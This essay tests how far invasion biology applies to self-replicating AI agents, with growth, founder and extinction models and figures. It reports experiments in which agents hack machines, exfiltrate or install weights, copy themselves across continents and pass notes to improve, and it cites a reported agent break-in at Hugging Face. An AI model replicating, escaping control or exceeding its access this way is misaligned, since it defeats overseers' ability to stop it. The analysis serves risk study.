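# Where the invasive species analogy breaks down for self-replicating AI agents

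## What does the comparison with invasive species claim, and how can it be tested?

An invasive species is a species that people have moved to a region outside its native range, where it establishes itself, spreads and does harm. A self-replicating AI agent is an AI system that can, without human help, set up another working copy of itself or another agent with the same aim. Since about 2018, biologists, AI researchers and journalists have likened such agents to invasive species. They usually mean it as a prediction that agents which escape will multiply and spread much as starlings or water hyacinth have. Often they also use it to argue for stopping the agents early, because an established species is very hard to remove.

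Both the prediction and the advice rely on invasion biology, the branch of ecology that studies what happens to organisms after people move them. It is less clear how well the field's findings apply to self-replicating AI agents. Unlike the organisms it studies, this software is made by people, copies itself without generations, runs on machines that people build and power, and may plan and hide. Each of these differences could make one finding inapplicable without affecting another.

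### The four stages of an invasion

The usual description of an invasion comes from *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011), which merged two older schemes. Botanists had mostly described barriers that a plant has to get past, while zoologists had described stages that an animal population goes through. The merged scheme has four stages (transport, introduction, establishment and spread), each with its own barriers. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, uses the same stages and barriers in its glossary entry *invasion stages*.

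The European starling went through all four stages of invasion in North America. Transport means crossing a geographical barrier, and the starlings crossed the Atlantic as cargo. Introduction means getting out of captivity or cultivation, so an animal in a zoo outside its native range has been transported but not introduced. Eugene Schieffelin released about sixty starlings in New York's Central Park in 1890 and about forty more the next year. Establishment means that a population sustains itself without new arrivals. Earlier releases of starlings in New York had failed, but Schieffelin's birds survived and bred. Blackburn and colleagues cite this as proof that a species can succeed in a place where it failed before. The birds' descendants then spread across the continent, reaching California by the 1940s, and farmers now lose fruit and grain to the flocks.

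A population can survive and breed but still fail to establish. In the framework, this happens if the geometric mean of its growth rate is negative over the long run. The geometric mean matters because growth multiplies. For example, a population that doubles in good years and loses 60 per cent in bad ones goes from 100 to 200 to 80. If the years keep alternating, it dies out, even though the arithmetic mean of the yearly changes is a gain of 20 per cent. Biologists therefore wait for a population to last several generations before they call it established.

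The Convention on Biological Diversity and US federal law take harm into account, but Blackburn and colleagues leave it out of the framework, partly because a species can do damage without establishing a population. Their example is a single fox that reached Garden Island, off Western Australia. Similarly, an AI agent that copies itself twice and then crashes can still wreck a hospital's records, so damage alone is poor evidence that a population of agents has become established.

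### What an agent needs in order to copy itself

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and other software carries them out. A new working agent therefore needs either a copy of the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) or access to a model that a company hosts. It also needs the surrounding software, compute (processors, memory and electricity), and a way to persist through a reboot or an unpaid bill. The agent population consists of all active agents that can help add more agents. A weights file on a disk does not count until somebody runs it.

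*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests published by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the most systematic breakdown of these needs. It divides them into four domains: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights (getting the file out of the developer's systems), replicating onto compute, and persisting there for long periods. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five leading models on them. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest variants. Models could start servers at cloud providers, write programs that spread by themselves, and take weights from lightly guarded systems. They struggled to pass the identity checks that firms run on new customers and to set up agents that stayed running.

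Black and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, but those capability results are out of date. By July 2026, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) could cite an experiment in which language models broke into other machines and copied themselves there without authorization.

The four domains remain more useful than the scores, though they only partly match the barriers of an invasion. Exfiltration resembles escape from captivity, persistence resembles survival, and replication onto compute resembles reproduction. None of the domains corresponds to the long-run growth rate, so a model could pass every task and still belong to a shrinking population if people shut agents down faster than the agents add new ones.

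Which barriers an agent meets also depends on what it copies. Most people picture an agent that copies its own weights. This is hard for a frontier model, which has to get a closely guarded file past the developer's security and then find hardware that can run it. *The Next Ecology*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that the hardware would be something like a million-dollar cluster. Small models need far less hardware. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has forecast that small replicators of this kind may be possible soon after the end of 2026, on hardware as modest as an Android TV box.

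An agent can also deploy an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. It then doesn't need to steal the weights, though it might still steal the compute. The new agent may run on a quite different model from its parent. For example, an agent built on a guarded frontier model could start up a downloaded one and give it the same aim. This is replication by the definition above, although a biologist would find it odd for a parent to produce offspring of a different species.

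The remaining possibility is an agent that runs on a provider's hosted model, using access it has stolen or bought. Such an agent copies very little, perhaps a program, some instructions and a password. *The Next Ecology* includes the guess that a model could earn enough from online jobs in a month to pay for its own subscription. But the provider receives every request and can close the account, and every agent that depends on that account would then stop at once.

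Counting agents is not always simple either. Michael Bailey, who studies internet worms and botnets at Georgia Tech, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that "self-replicating" is something of a misnomer for what Anthropic tested. The models did things like sharding, which means splitting one model across several machines, and Bailey considers that unlike what a worm or a virus does. Ten devices that together hold one model are one agent, so the number of compromised devices can overstate the population. Nugen (2025) argues more broadly in *Darwin in the machine*, a critique of evolutionary language in AI research, that biological words encourage people to picture AI systems as separate, autonomous individuals. That is a fair warning about the word "species", but it is a weaker objection to counting running agents, provided the counter first defines where one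 agent ends and the next begins.

### Who has drawn the comparison

An early version of the comparison used weeds. In the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018), the diplomat Joelle Jenny explained a scenario she had written for the Forum's annual report on global risks. Firms build general-purpose programs to keep data flowing through, say, a supply chain. They gradually let these programs hide from antivirus software, copy themselves and alter their own code, until the programs spread out of control and clog the internet's memory and bandwidth. No one has to intend harm for this to happen. Jenny inferred a need for legislation, monitoring of risks to the whole network, and kill switches that could disable a runaway program remotely. She based these proposals mostly on how insecure the internet already was, and hardly at all on how weeds spread.

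"In the long run, AIs could be thought of as an invasive species," Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in Fox News' *AI could go 'Terminator,' gain upper hand over humans* in April 2023. He inferred that ordinary people would lose their place. In his argument, companies under competitive pressure hand over more and more jobs to AI, and the systems that customers choose are the ones that spread. No system escapes in this account, so a biologist would sooner compare it with a crop that farmers keep planting than with a bird that got out of its cage.

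The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023) compared self-replicating AIs with "viruses or other invasive organisms" and inferred that they could spread uncontrollably, use up the earth's resources and disrupt ecosystems. His evidence comes from digital organisms, short self-copying programs that mutate and compete for processor time. In one experiment, a researcher removed the fast-growing mutants by testing each of them in a separate environment, but mutants soon evolved that paused their growth during the test. Rainey stresses that these programs are far simpler than current AI. The experiment is also evidence about natural selection rather than invasion, and a species can invade without evolving anything remarkable, as starlings did when they spread across North America.

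Others have made a similar comparison without using the phrase "invasive species". The investor Elad Gil, for example, imagines that once robots give AI a physical presence, AI and humans will be two species that have to settle who gets a lithium mine.

The phrase returned in the spring of 2026, in press coverage of a paper in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, home to part of the team, announced the paper's publication on 20 April. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, argues that AI systems able to undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, puts the comparison in quotation marks, as if quoting a researcher, but the article contains no such quotation. Its biological parallels are bacteria that resist antibiotics and pests that resist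 pesticides. A few weeks later, Edwards (2026), in *Scientists warn AI could become capable of Darwinian evolution*, stated as fact that researchers had compared advanced AI to invasive species.

The phrase "invasive species" probably came from the press rather than the researchers. In the abstract, the researchers contrast "breeder" scenarios, where humans control which systems reproduce, with "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human control. In their July reply to a critic, Müller and colleagues discuss breeding and viruses that jump from animals to people, but they never mention invasive species. Even if the phrase appears in the body of the paper, it would change little, because the argument is about selection among AI systems, which can happen whether or not those systems move into new territory.

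People have compared AI to invasive species for eight years but have used few of the results of invasion biology. Jenny, Hendrycks and Rainey do not use its findings on how many arrivals a population needs to become established, how fast it spreads or when eradication works. Those findings are what would make the comparison useful, if they apply to AI agents.

### A test for what carries over

The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), distinguished the resemblances between two cases from the causal relations within each. Paul Bartha, in his *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article on analogical reasoning, asks for a clear connection in the familiar case between the shared features and the conclusion, and for no critical difference that would block the same connection in the new case. By these standards, a finding about invasive species carries over to AI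 agents only if its cause is also present among them.

Ecologists already reason this way within their own field. Hoffmann and Courchamp (2016) argued that species that reach new places by themselves are scientifically identical to species that people bring, because both face the same barriers of survival, reproduction and dispersal. The only difference they saw was that people bring more individuals and more species. Ecologists can therefore apply a finding about survival after arrival from one group to the other unchanged, but they need to adjust any finding that depends on the number of arrivals.

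Shared mathematics is a weaker basis for the comparison. Washburne, in *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, points out that ecologists, economists and financial analysts use the same equations for competition, which makes ecological models easy to borrow. But an equation transfers a result only where its terms stand for something real in both cases. Compound interest and a growing flock of starlings follow the same formula, but a shortage of nest holes would slow only the starlings' growth.

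The starlings' failures before 1890 show that one failed introduction does not mean the next will fail, even with the same species in the same place. Blackburn and colleagues attribute this partly to how many individuals arrived each time and to luck. Attempts by AI agents also vary with circumstances and chance. An administrator may be online, a password may have changed that morning, or the model may make a bad guess that it would not make again. The scoring in RepliBench depends on such variation, since it credits a model that succeeds at least once in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). Because the cause of the starling finding is present in AI agents, the finding applies to them too, and one failed escape is weak evidence that the next will fail.

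The starlings' spread west gives no reason to expect that agents will find it harder to spread as they get farther from where they escaped. Blackburn and colleagues observe that the farther an introduced species spreads, the less its surroundings resemble the place where it started, so it has to establish itself repeatedly under less familiar conditions. This happens because a population mostly advances from one place to the next, and neighbouring places tend to have more similar climates and habitats than distant ones. But an agent can move from a server in Virginia to an identical rented server in Singapore as easily as to one in the next rack, and it finds the same operating system there.

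A finding that fails the test may still be true of agents for some other reason, but then invasion biology is no evidence for it. Software can encounter unfamiliar surroundings too. Digital Trends reports that in Anthropic's tests, a small model got inference (running a trained model to produce output) working on eight of nine types of hardware. The ninth type could stop such an agent as easily in the building where it started as on another continent.

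## How does copying software differ from breeding?

Starlings cannot breed until they are about a year old, so Schieffelin's birds in Central Park could not have doubled their numbers in a week, however well they fed. A new agent that runs on the same weights and software as its parent can do everything its parent could do from the moment it starts, including setting up another agent. Biologists' findings about how fast introduced populations grow depend partly on the delay before new organisms can reproduce. Their findings about small groups of founders depend partly on how organisms lose and reshuffle genes when they breed.

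### Why organisms have a speed limit

Any population grows exponentially while it has plenty of food and space, and each species has a maximum rate. That rate is roughly

r = ln(R₀) / G

where R₀ is the average number of offspring per individual per generation, and G is the generation time, the average age at which mothers give birth. The doubling time, which is how long the population takes to double, is ln(2) / r. Because the formula takes the logarithm of R₀, large litters help less than one might expect. Raising R₀ from 3 to 30 only about triples the growth rate, but cutting the generation time to a tenth multiplies it by ten.

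Generation time increases with body size. Savage, Gillooly and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Body Size and Temperature on Population Growth*, derived the relationship from metabolism. A gram of elephant uses energy more slowly than a gram of mouse, so an elephant takes longer to build its body and reach breeding age. In their theory, generation time rises with body mass to the power 1/4, so the maximum population growth rate falls with mass to the power −1/4. At the same body temperature, a species 10,000 times heavier than another would have a tenth of its maximum growth rate.

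They checked this against thirty species, from single-celled algae to fish and rodents, whose masses span twelve orders of magnitude. The fitted exponent was −0.22, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.20 to −0.23. The estimate is close to −0.25, but the interval excludes that value, and Savage and colleagues suggest that differences between groups of species may explain the discrepancy. Other ecologists, using different data and statistics, have failed to find a universal quarter-power rule for metabolism. The exact exponent matters little for the comparison with agents, because heavier species grow more slowly on all of these estimates and every species needs time to build an adult.

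Introduced species multiply at very different rates. Feral horse herds in the western United States grow by 15 to 20 per cent a year, according to the National Research Council's *Using Science to Improve the BLM Wild Horse and Burro Program* (2013), so they double in four or five years. The reindeer that the US Coast Guard released on an island in the Bering Sea increased from 29 in 1944 to 1,350 in 1957, doubling about every 2.3 years, according to David Klein's *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (1968). Penfound and Earle, in *The Biology of the Water Hyacinth* (1948), found that the floating plants doubled in number roughly every two weeks in Louisiana.

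Water hyacinth is also the most similar of these to software, because it mostly copies itself. A plant puts out runners, and each runner produces a daughter plant with the same genes. Copying still takes two weeks, because each daughter has to grow its own leaves and roots from light, water and nutrients. Even an organism that clones itself is limited by the time it takes to build a new body.

### Transfer, set-up and the next machine

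An agent does not have to build a body for its copy, because people have already built the computer the copy will run on. The agent still has to gain access to that computer, transfer the files to it and get them running.

If the weights take up 100 gigabytes (800 gigabits), sending them over a connection that carries one gigabit per second takes 800 seconds, or just over 13 minutes. Transfer time is directly proportional to size, so a terabyte would take ten times as long, or a little over two hours. An animal ten times as heavy as another has a generation only about 1.8 times as long. Transfer time therefore rises more steeply with size than generation time does, but from a far lower starting point.

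Many agents could copy themselves in less time. Connections inside data centres often carry ten gigabits per second or more. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), Anthropic's account of its replication tests, points out that an agent could download its weights again from a public site, so a slow connection at the parent's end need not delay it. Agents that use a hosted model need to transfer almost nothing. The few text files that define the agents in *Personality self-replicators*, an Alignment Forum post, would cross the same connection in well under a second.

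Set-up usually takes longer than the transfer because it involves trial and error. The agent has to install the software that runs the model, fit the model to whatever processor and memory it finds, and fix what goes wrong. The search for a machine could take seconds or fail altogether. An agent can search for its next machine while it is still sending a file to the last one, so the total time can be less than the sum of the three steps. The slowest step limits how fast the agent can copy itself, and on a fast connection that step is rarely the transfer.

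### What Palisade measured

The most detailed measurements of copying come from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The researchers told an agent to break into another computer on a test network, install a model there and get it to answer requests. They gave the agent no further help, and each target had one deliberate weakness and no defences. They did more than a thousand runs and counted one as a success only if the newly installed model responded.

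Agents built on open-weight models copied their own weights. Agents built on Claude and GPT models could not, because the developers keep those weights private, so they installed Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B instead. The results below are all for the same target and exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model running the agent | Weights it installed | Working copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
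| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The success rate of Anthropic's models at self-replication rose from 6 per cent to 81 per cent, reached by Opus 4.6, in less than a year. But a population of agents could not sustain that rate, because the agent that Opus 4.6 leaves behind runs on Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in only 19 per cent of its own runs. After the first replication, growth depends on how well the offspring can replicate. The difference between parent and offspring hardly matters for starlings, because their chicks grow up to be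 about as good at breeding as their parents.

The models found it harder to get a copy working than to break into the target. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of runs, more than three times as often as it produced a working copy. Claude Opus 4.5 got the weights onto the target in 86 per cent of runs, but the installed model answered in only 16 per cent. UK AISI, which published RepliBench, had reported a similar pattern in which models did well at obtaining compute but struggled to replicate onto it.

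Air and colleagues tested whether the copies could make further copies. They started new runs from successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B, and the success rate fell from 19 per cent to 9 and then to 6. The targets had different weaknesses each time, so the drop doesn't show that the copies were getting worse. In a separate test, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then to Finland, then to India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, about 54 minutes each. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy could still continue.

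Palisade's simulator of unchecked spread reaches about 13,000 copies in 12 hours, which is 13.7 doublings, or one every 53 minutes. This doubling time nearly matches the time per copy in the test across three continents, as one would expect if every agent always found a machine and never failed.

Failures lengthen the doubling time. If each attempt takes a time T and succeeds with probability p, the population multiplies by 1 + p in every period T, and it doubles in

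T × ln(2) / ln(1 + p)

If each attempt takes 54 minutes, the doubling time is about 2.2 hours at Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33 per cent and about 3.6 hours at Qwen3.5-122B's rate of 19 per cent. Both figures assume that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and that nobody shuts any agents down.

Growth at these speeds could not last. At one doubling every 53 minutes, a single agent would become a million in under 18 hours, and each copy of the agents Palisade tested needs a server with data-centre processors. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding servers like these that are reachable and poorly defended. Their own agents did not have to search, because the instructions named the target. In remarks to The Guardian, reprinted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments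 to "soft jelly". He expected the results to look much less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

### Why Anthropic expects slower growth

Zhou and Freeman put the doubling time of a small replicator at "days", and Digital Trends gives Anthropic's figure as roughly one day. Both are more than twenty times as long as the doubling time in Palisade's simulation.

Most of the gap comes from the hardware. Zhou and Freeman were considering household devices such as Android TV boxes, which run language models slowly. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and everything an agent does to set up a copy uses tokens. *Anthropic惊人预警*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that fifteen linked TV boxes ran a mid-sized model at 0.39 tokens per second. If an agent needed 100,000 tokens to set up a copy, it would take about three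 days at that speed, but about half an hour at 50 tokens per second, an ordinary speed for a data-centre processor. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) also reports that parts of the process could take days on low-powered hardware.

Growth also depends on how many machines each agent needs. A population that needs fifteen TV boxes to run one model has to take over fifteen more for each agent it adds, whereas Palisade's agents needed one server each.

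The two estimates are therefore compatible, because Palisade's applies to fast agents that can run on relatively few computers, and Anthropic's to slow agents that could run on a great many. No one has observed either growth rate in a population. Palisade's estimate is based on short chains of copies and a simulation. Anthropic's is about agents that do not yet work reliably, since models with 30 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file) or fewer still make mistakes when they combine the steps. In Anthropic's simplified tests, completing the whole sequence required a model at least as strong as GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model.

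Even the slower estimate leaves people much less time to react than biologists usually have. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. In that time, a population that doubles every three days grows about tenfold, and one that doubles every day grows about a thousandfold. A ten-day delay in noticing reindeer on an island would matter little, because the herd would barely grow.

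### What founders pass on

When a few individuals start a new population, they bring only a sample of their species' genes, which biologists call a genetic bottleneck. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, so ten founders carry twenty. If a variant makes up 5 per cent of the copies in the native range, the chance that all twenty founding copies lack it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The new population has less variation for natural selection to work on. Relatives also mate with each other, so their offspring are more likely to inherit the same harmful gene from both parents.

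Estoup, Ravigné and colleagues argued in *Is There a Genetic Paradox of Biological Invasion?* (2016) that the success of introduced species is, in most cases, less paradoxical than it looks. Many introduced populations lose little genetic variation because people bring in individuals repeatedly and from several places. Others have little need to adapt because their new environment is similar to their old one. A population can also lose variation in the stretches of DNA that biologists usually measure while keeping much of it in the traits that affect survival.

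Agents that copy their own weights avoid the bottleneck because each copy receives the complete file. Software can confirm this with a checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if even one bit does. An agent also needs no mate, so a single agent can found a population.

Clonal organisms also produce nearly identical copies of themselves, and some are successful invaders. Zhang, Zhang and Barrett, in *Genetic uniformity characterizes the invasive spread of water hyacinth* (2010), found that most of the introduced populations they sampled consisted of a single clone. The plant has spread across several continents with very little genetic variation, so there is no reason to expect identical weights alone to stop a population of agents from spreading.

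The drawback of uniformity is that whatever kills one copy may kill them all. In *Biological control and the reproductive mode of weeds* (1981), Burdon and Marshall compared attempts to control weeds by releasing insects or diseases that attack them. The attempts worked better against weeds that reproduce asexually, which Burdon and Marshall attributed to their lower genetic variation. Chaboudez and Sheppard questioned the pattern in a 1995 reanalysis, so it is weak evidence even for plants. The reasoning still applies to software, because an input that reliably crashes a model will crash every agent that runs the same weights in the same way.

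Agents with identical weights can behave quite differently. In Palisade's experiments, Qwen3.5-122B refused to take part in 62 per cent of runs against the first target, in none against the second and in 78 per cent at the third stage. All the copies shared a tendency to refuse, which hinders spread, but how often they refused varied with the circumstances. The copies also differed in their folders, start-up scripts and settings, because each agent made its own choices when it installed the next one.

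None of this alters the weights. Michael Bailey, the Georgia Tech researcher, told Engadget that some conventional worms change their behaviour and their recognisable signature as they spread. He thinks an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do the same, which Anthropic did not attempt. If a botnet did retrain its models, their weights would start to differ, and the comparison with a single clone would fit less well.

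### Selection and inherited learning

A population of agents can improve even if its weights never change, because agents can pass on written notes. In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation, in *Selection and Covariance*, that separates this kind of improvement from natural selection:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is any measurable trait, such as an agent's chance of setting up a working copy. The number of descendants an individual leaves is w, and w̄ is the average of w across the population. Δz̄ is the change in the average of z from one generation to the next. If an agent keeps running, it counts as one of its own descendants.

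The covariance term, Cov(w, z), measures selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The transmission term, E(w Δz), measures how much descendants differ from their parents, averaged over the population and weighted by the number of descendants.

Suppose two agents each have an 80 per cent chance of success and two others each have a 40 per cent chance, so the average is 60 per cent. Each of the better agents leaves three descendants, each of the worse ones leaves one, and all descendants are exactly like their parents. The next generation has six agents at 80 per cent and two at 40, so the average rises to 70. No agent has learned anything, so the whole increase comes from selection.

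Now suppose that each of the four agents leaves two descendants, but every descendant reads its parent's notes and does ten percentage points better than its parent. The average again rises from 60 to 70. This time the covariance term is zero, because the better agents leave no more descendants than the worse ones, and the whole increase comes from transmission.

Anthropic's experiment with notes resembles the second case. Its researchers had Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, set up inference. According to 华尔街见闻, a failing run wrote down its mistakes before it restarted, and the next run read the notes. The model had no help from people or from a stronger model. Digital Trends reports that the success rate rose from 45 per cent to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. If each run had one successor, as these accounts suggest, selection played no part, and the transmission term accounts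 for all 39 percentage points.

Some animals pass on learning too. *Ontogeny of pine cone opening behaviour in the black rat* (Aisner and Terkel, 1992) describes rats that feed on pine seeds in Israeli plantations. Pups learn to strip the cones by growing up with a mother who does it, and rats from elsewhere rarely work it out alone. The skill lets the rats live in forests where they would otherwise go hungry. But the pups end up about as skilled as their mothers, so the transmission term is close to zero. In Anthropic's experiment, the successors did better than their predecessors, and the gains added up over several generations.

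The notes speed up population growth, but only to a limited extent. If set-up were the only step that could fail, the formula would give a doubling time of about 1.9 times the length of one attempt at 45 per cent success, and about 1.1 times at 84 per cent. Perfect notes would reduce it only to the length of one attempt. To grow faster, the agents would have to shorten the attempts or make several copies at once. A wrong note may also mislead every agent that reads it, which would make the transmission term negative.

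A small founding population of animals usually adapts slowly because it has little genetic variation for selection to act on. Agents that keep notes can inherit what earlier generations learned, an advantage invasive species seldom have, so a lack of variation is not a reason to expect them to adapt slowly. In Anthropic's test, the runs improved within five generations although they all had identical weights.

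Agents' ability to pass notes to their copies also changes what a defender should do. Removing the most successful agents weakens selection, but the remaining agents can keep learning if they still have the notes. Deleting the notes or cutting off access to them would stop that, though this is harder if agents share notes widely rather than only with their own copies. Digital Trends mentions that OpenAI's agents left notes for each other when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.

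### Which findings about growth and founders apply to agents

Self-replicating agents, like organisms, grow exponentially under good conditions because each individual adds others at some average rate, and those add more. The biological link between growth rate and body size does not apply to agents, which have no bodies to build. Biological doubling times, and the decades that starlings took to reach California, are therefore no guide to how long agents would take to spread.

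Capellini and colleagues also found, in *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* (2015), that mammals with larger and more frequent litters were more likely to establish themselves and spread. One likely reason is that a small population can die out through bad luck, and a fast-growing one does not stay small for long. Likewise, other things being equal, an agent that copies itself in an hour is more likely to establish a population than one that takes a week, because an administrator has less time to find and remove the first few copies.

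The advantage of having many founders only partly applies to AI agents. More founders bring a species more genetic variety, but agents that all have the same weights don't gain any. More founders also make it less likely that one accident will wipe out the whole group, and agents benefit from that if they can fail separately. Ten agents on ten unrelated servers are safer than one, but ten agents that share one stolen cloud account are hardly safer, since they would all lose it together.

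## Do most escaped agents die out, as most introduced species do?

Nobody knows what share of escaped agents die out, because nobody has a list of escapes. Biologists have lists of introduced birds, fish and plants, but they still disagree about how many introduced species fail. Their percentages are of little use for predicting what agents will do, but their explanations of why small founding groups die out are more useful, because some of the causes also affect software.

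### How often introduced species fail

The best-known estimate is the tens rule, which Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter set out in *The Varying Success of Invaders* (1996). About one in ten imported species escapes into the wild, about one in ten of those establishes itself, and about one in ten of the established species becomes a pest. Williamson and Fitter used "one in ten" to mean anything from 5 to 20 per cent.

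Introduced vertebrates do much better than the tens rule predicts. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, studied all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. About half of the species that people introduced to the other continent established themselves, and about half of those spread. Roughly one introduced species in four therefore became invasive, compared with the one in a hundred expected under the rule. Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues (2012), in *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders*, found similar establishment rates worldwide. Amphibians established themselves in 206 of 371 recorded introductions (56 per cent), and reptiles in 560 of 1,201 (47 per cent).

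Poor record-keeping may explain part of the difference. Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012), in *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, argued that many failed introductions go unreported, which makes the success rate look higher than it is. Jeschke told the Cary Institute that he and Strayer chose larger vertebrates because the historical records are better, and that people often introduced these animals on purpose. That also gave the animals an advantage, since someone who wants deer to hunt will probably release several healthy ones in suitable habitat.

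The rate also depends on whether one counts species or releases. Around the time of Schieffelin's releases in New York, someone released 35 pairs of starlings in Portland, Oregon. Those birds apparently died out, according to *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds*, and the first accepted record of the species in Oregon dates from 1943. The starling is a success in a count of species introduced to the United States, but a count of releases would also include the failure in Portland.

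For agents, the rate per escape is more useful, because the same model could escape many times. Suppose each escape has a 1 per cent chance of founding a lasting population. Most escapes would fail, but after a hundred independent escapes the chance that at least one had succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

The tens rule does not carry over to agents, because it is an average across species and places, with no single cause to look for among agents. Even among plants, the average varies a good deal from place to place. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, examined the last step of the rule, the share of established plants that become invasive. According to NE CASC's *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary from their research centre, that share was as high as 33 per cent on tropical islands and as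 low as 7.2 per cent on some continental mainlands.

### Why the number of founders matters

Propagule pressure, meaning how many individuals arrive and how often, predicts establishment more consistently than almost any other factor biologists have tested. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies that reported 96 relationships between propagule pressure and establishment. The average effect was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44, and it was positive in every subset of the data. The analysis did not support some critics' suspicion that the effect came mostly from the well-documented bird releases in New Zealand.

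The clearest numbers come from 11 studies in which researchers chose how many founders to release and then recorded which populations survived. Each tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11, with a 95 per cent interval from 7 to 18.5. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If ten founders had a 20 per cent chance, their odds would be 0.25. A hundred founders would then have odds of about 2.8, or a roughly 74 per cent chance.

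Most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 founders, but success never became certain. *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success* also found a limit in a simulated plant community, where raising arrivals to 100 individuals a year did not increase the number of successful invasions. The experiments in the meta-analysis set a fairly low bar for success, since a population could count as established after little more than one generation.

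Cassey and colleagues advise keeping releases of alien species in single figures, or preferably at zero. Zero is good advice for agents too, but the range from 10 to 100 comes from experiments on animals and may not apply to software. Agents might need fewer founders. In the meta-analysis, the number released had a somewhat weaker effect in plants than in animals, perhaps because many plants can reproduce without a partner, as agents can. This is weak evidence, though, because only 10 of the 96 relationships were about plants.

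### The chance that a few agents establish a population

A small population can die out by chance even when conditions favour growth. To see how likely this is, suppose each agent sets up new agents at an average rate b (the birth rate) and stops running at an average rate d (the death rate). Let e be the chance that an agent and all its descendants eventually die out.

The first thing to happen to that agent is either that it stops, with probability d/(b + d), or that it sets up another agent, with probability b/(b + d). If it stops, the line has ended. If it sets up another agent, there are now two lines, and both die out with probability e². Therefore

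e = d/(b + d) + e² × b/(b + d)

This equation has two solutions, e = 1 and e = d/b. When agents stop at least as fast as they multiply, extinction is certain. When they multiply faster, the chance of extinction is d/b. If there are n founders and their fates are independent, all n lines die out with probability (d/b)ⁿ, so the chance of establishment is

1 − (d/b)ⁿ

If d/b = 0.9, each agent sets up 1.11 others on average before it stops, so the population tends to grow. But a single founder has only a 10 per cent chance of establishing a population, compared with 65 per cent for ten founders and more than 99 per cent for fifty.

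In Palisade's experiments, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 per cent of its attempts to copy itself, at 54 minutes per attempt, so an agent would copy itself about every 4.7 hours. At that rate, defenders would have to stop agents within roughly 4.7 hours on average to make extinction certain. Companies usually take days to notice an intruder, but agents would probably copy themselves much more slowly on real networks than on Palisade's undefended one.

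The formula also assumes that founders fail independently, which is often untrue of copies. If a single fix, such as a patch for a flaw they all exploit to break in, has a 50% chance of removing all of them, the chance of establishment is half what the formula gives.

| Founders | Chance if they fail separately | Chance if one fix may also remove them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 33% |
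| 50 | 99.5% | 49.7% |

Adding more founders can raise the chance above 50 per cent only if the founders differ. If the fifty agents consisted of five groups of ten, each with its own model, accounts, way of breaking in and 0.5 risk of a fix, the chance that at least one group established itself would be about 86 per cent.

A hard winter in New York can kill every starling released there, but not those in Australia. Closing a single account can stop agents on several continents at once. The number of founders therefore predicts survival less well for agents than for animals, unless one also knows how much the founders have in common.

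### Why some populations shrink when they are small

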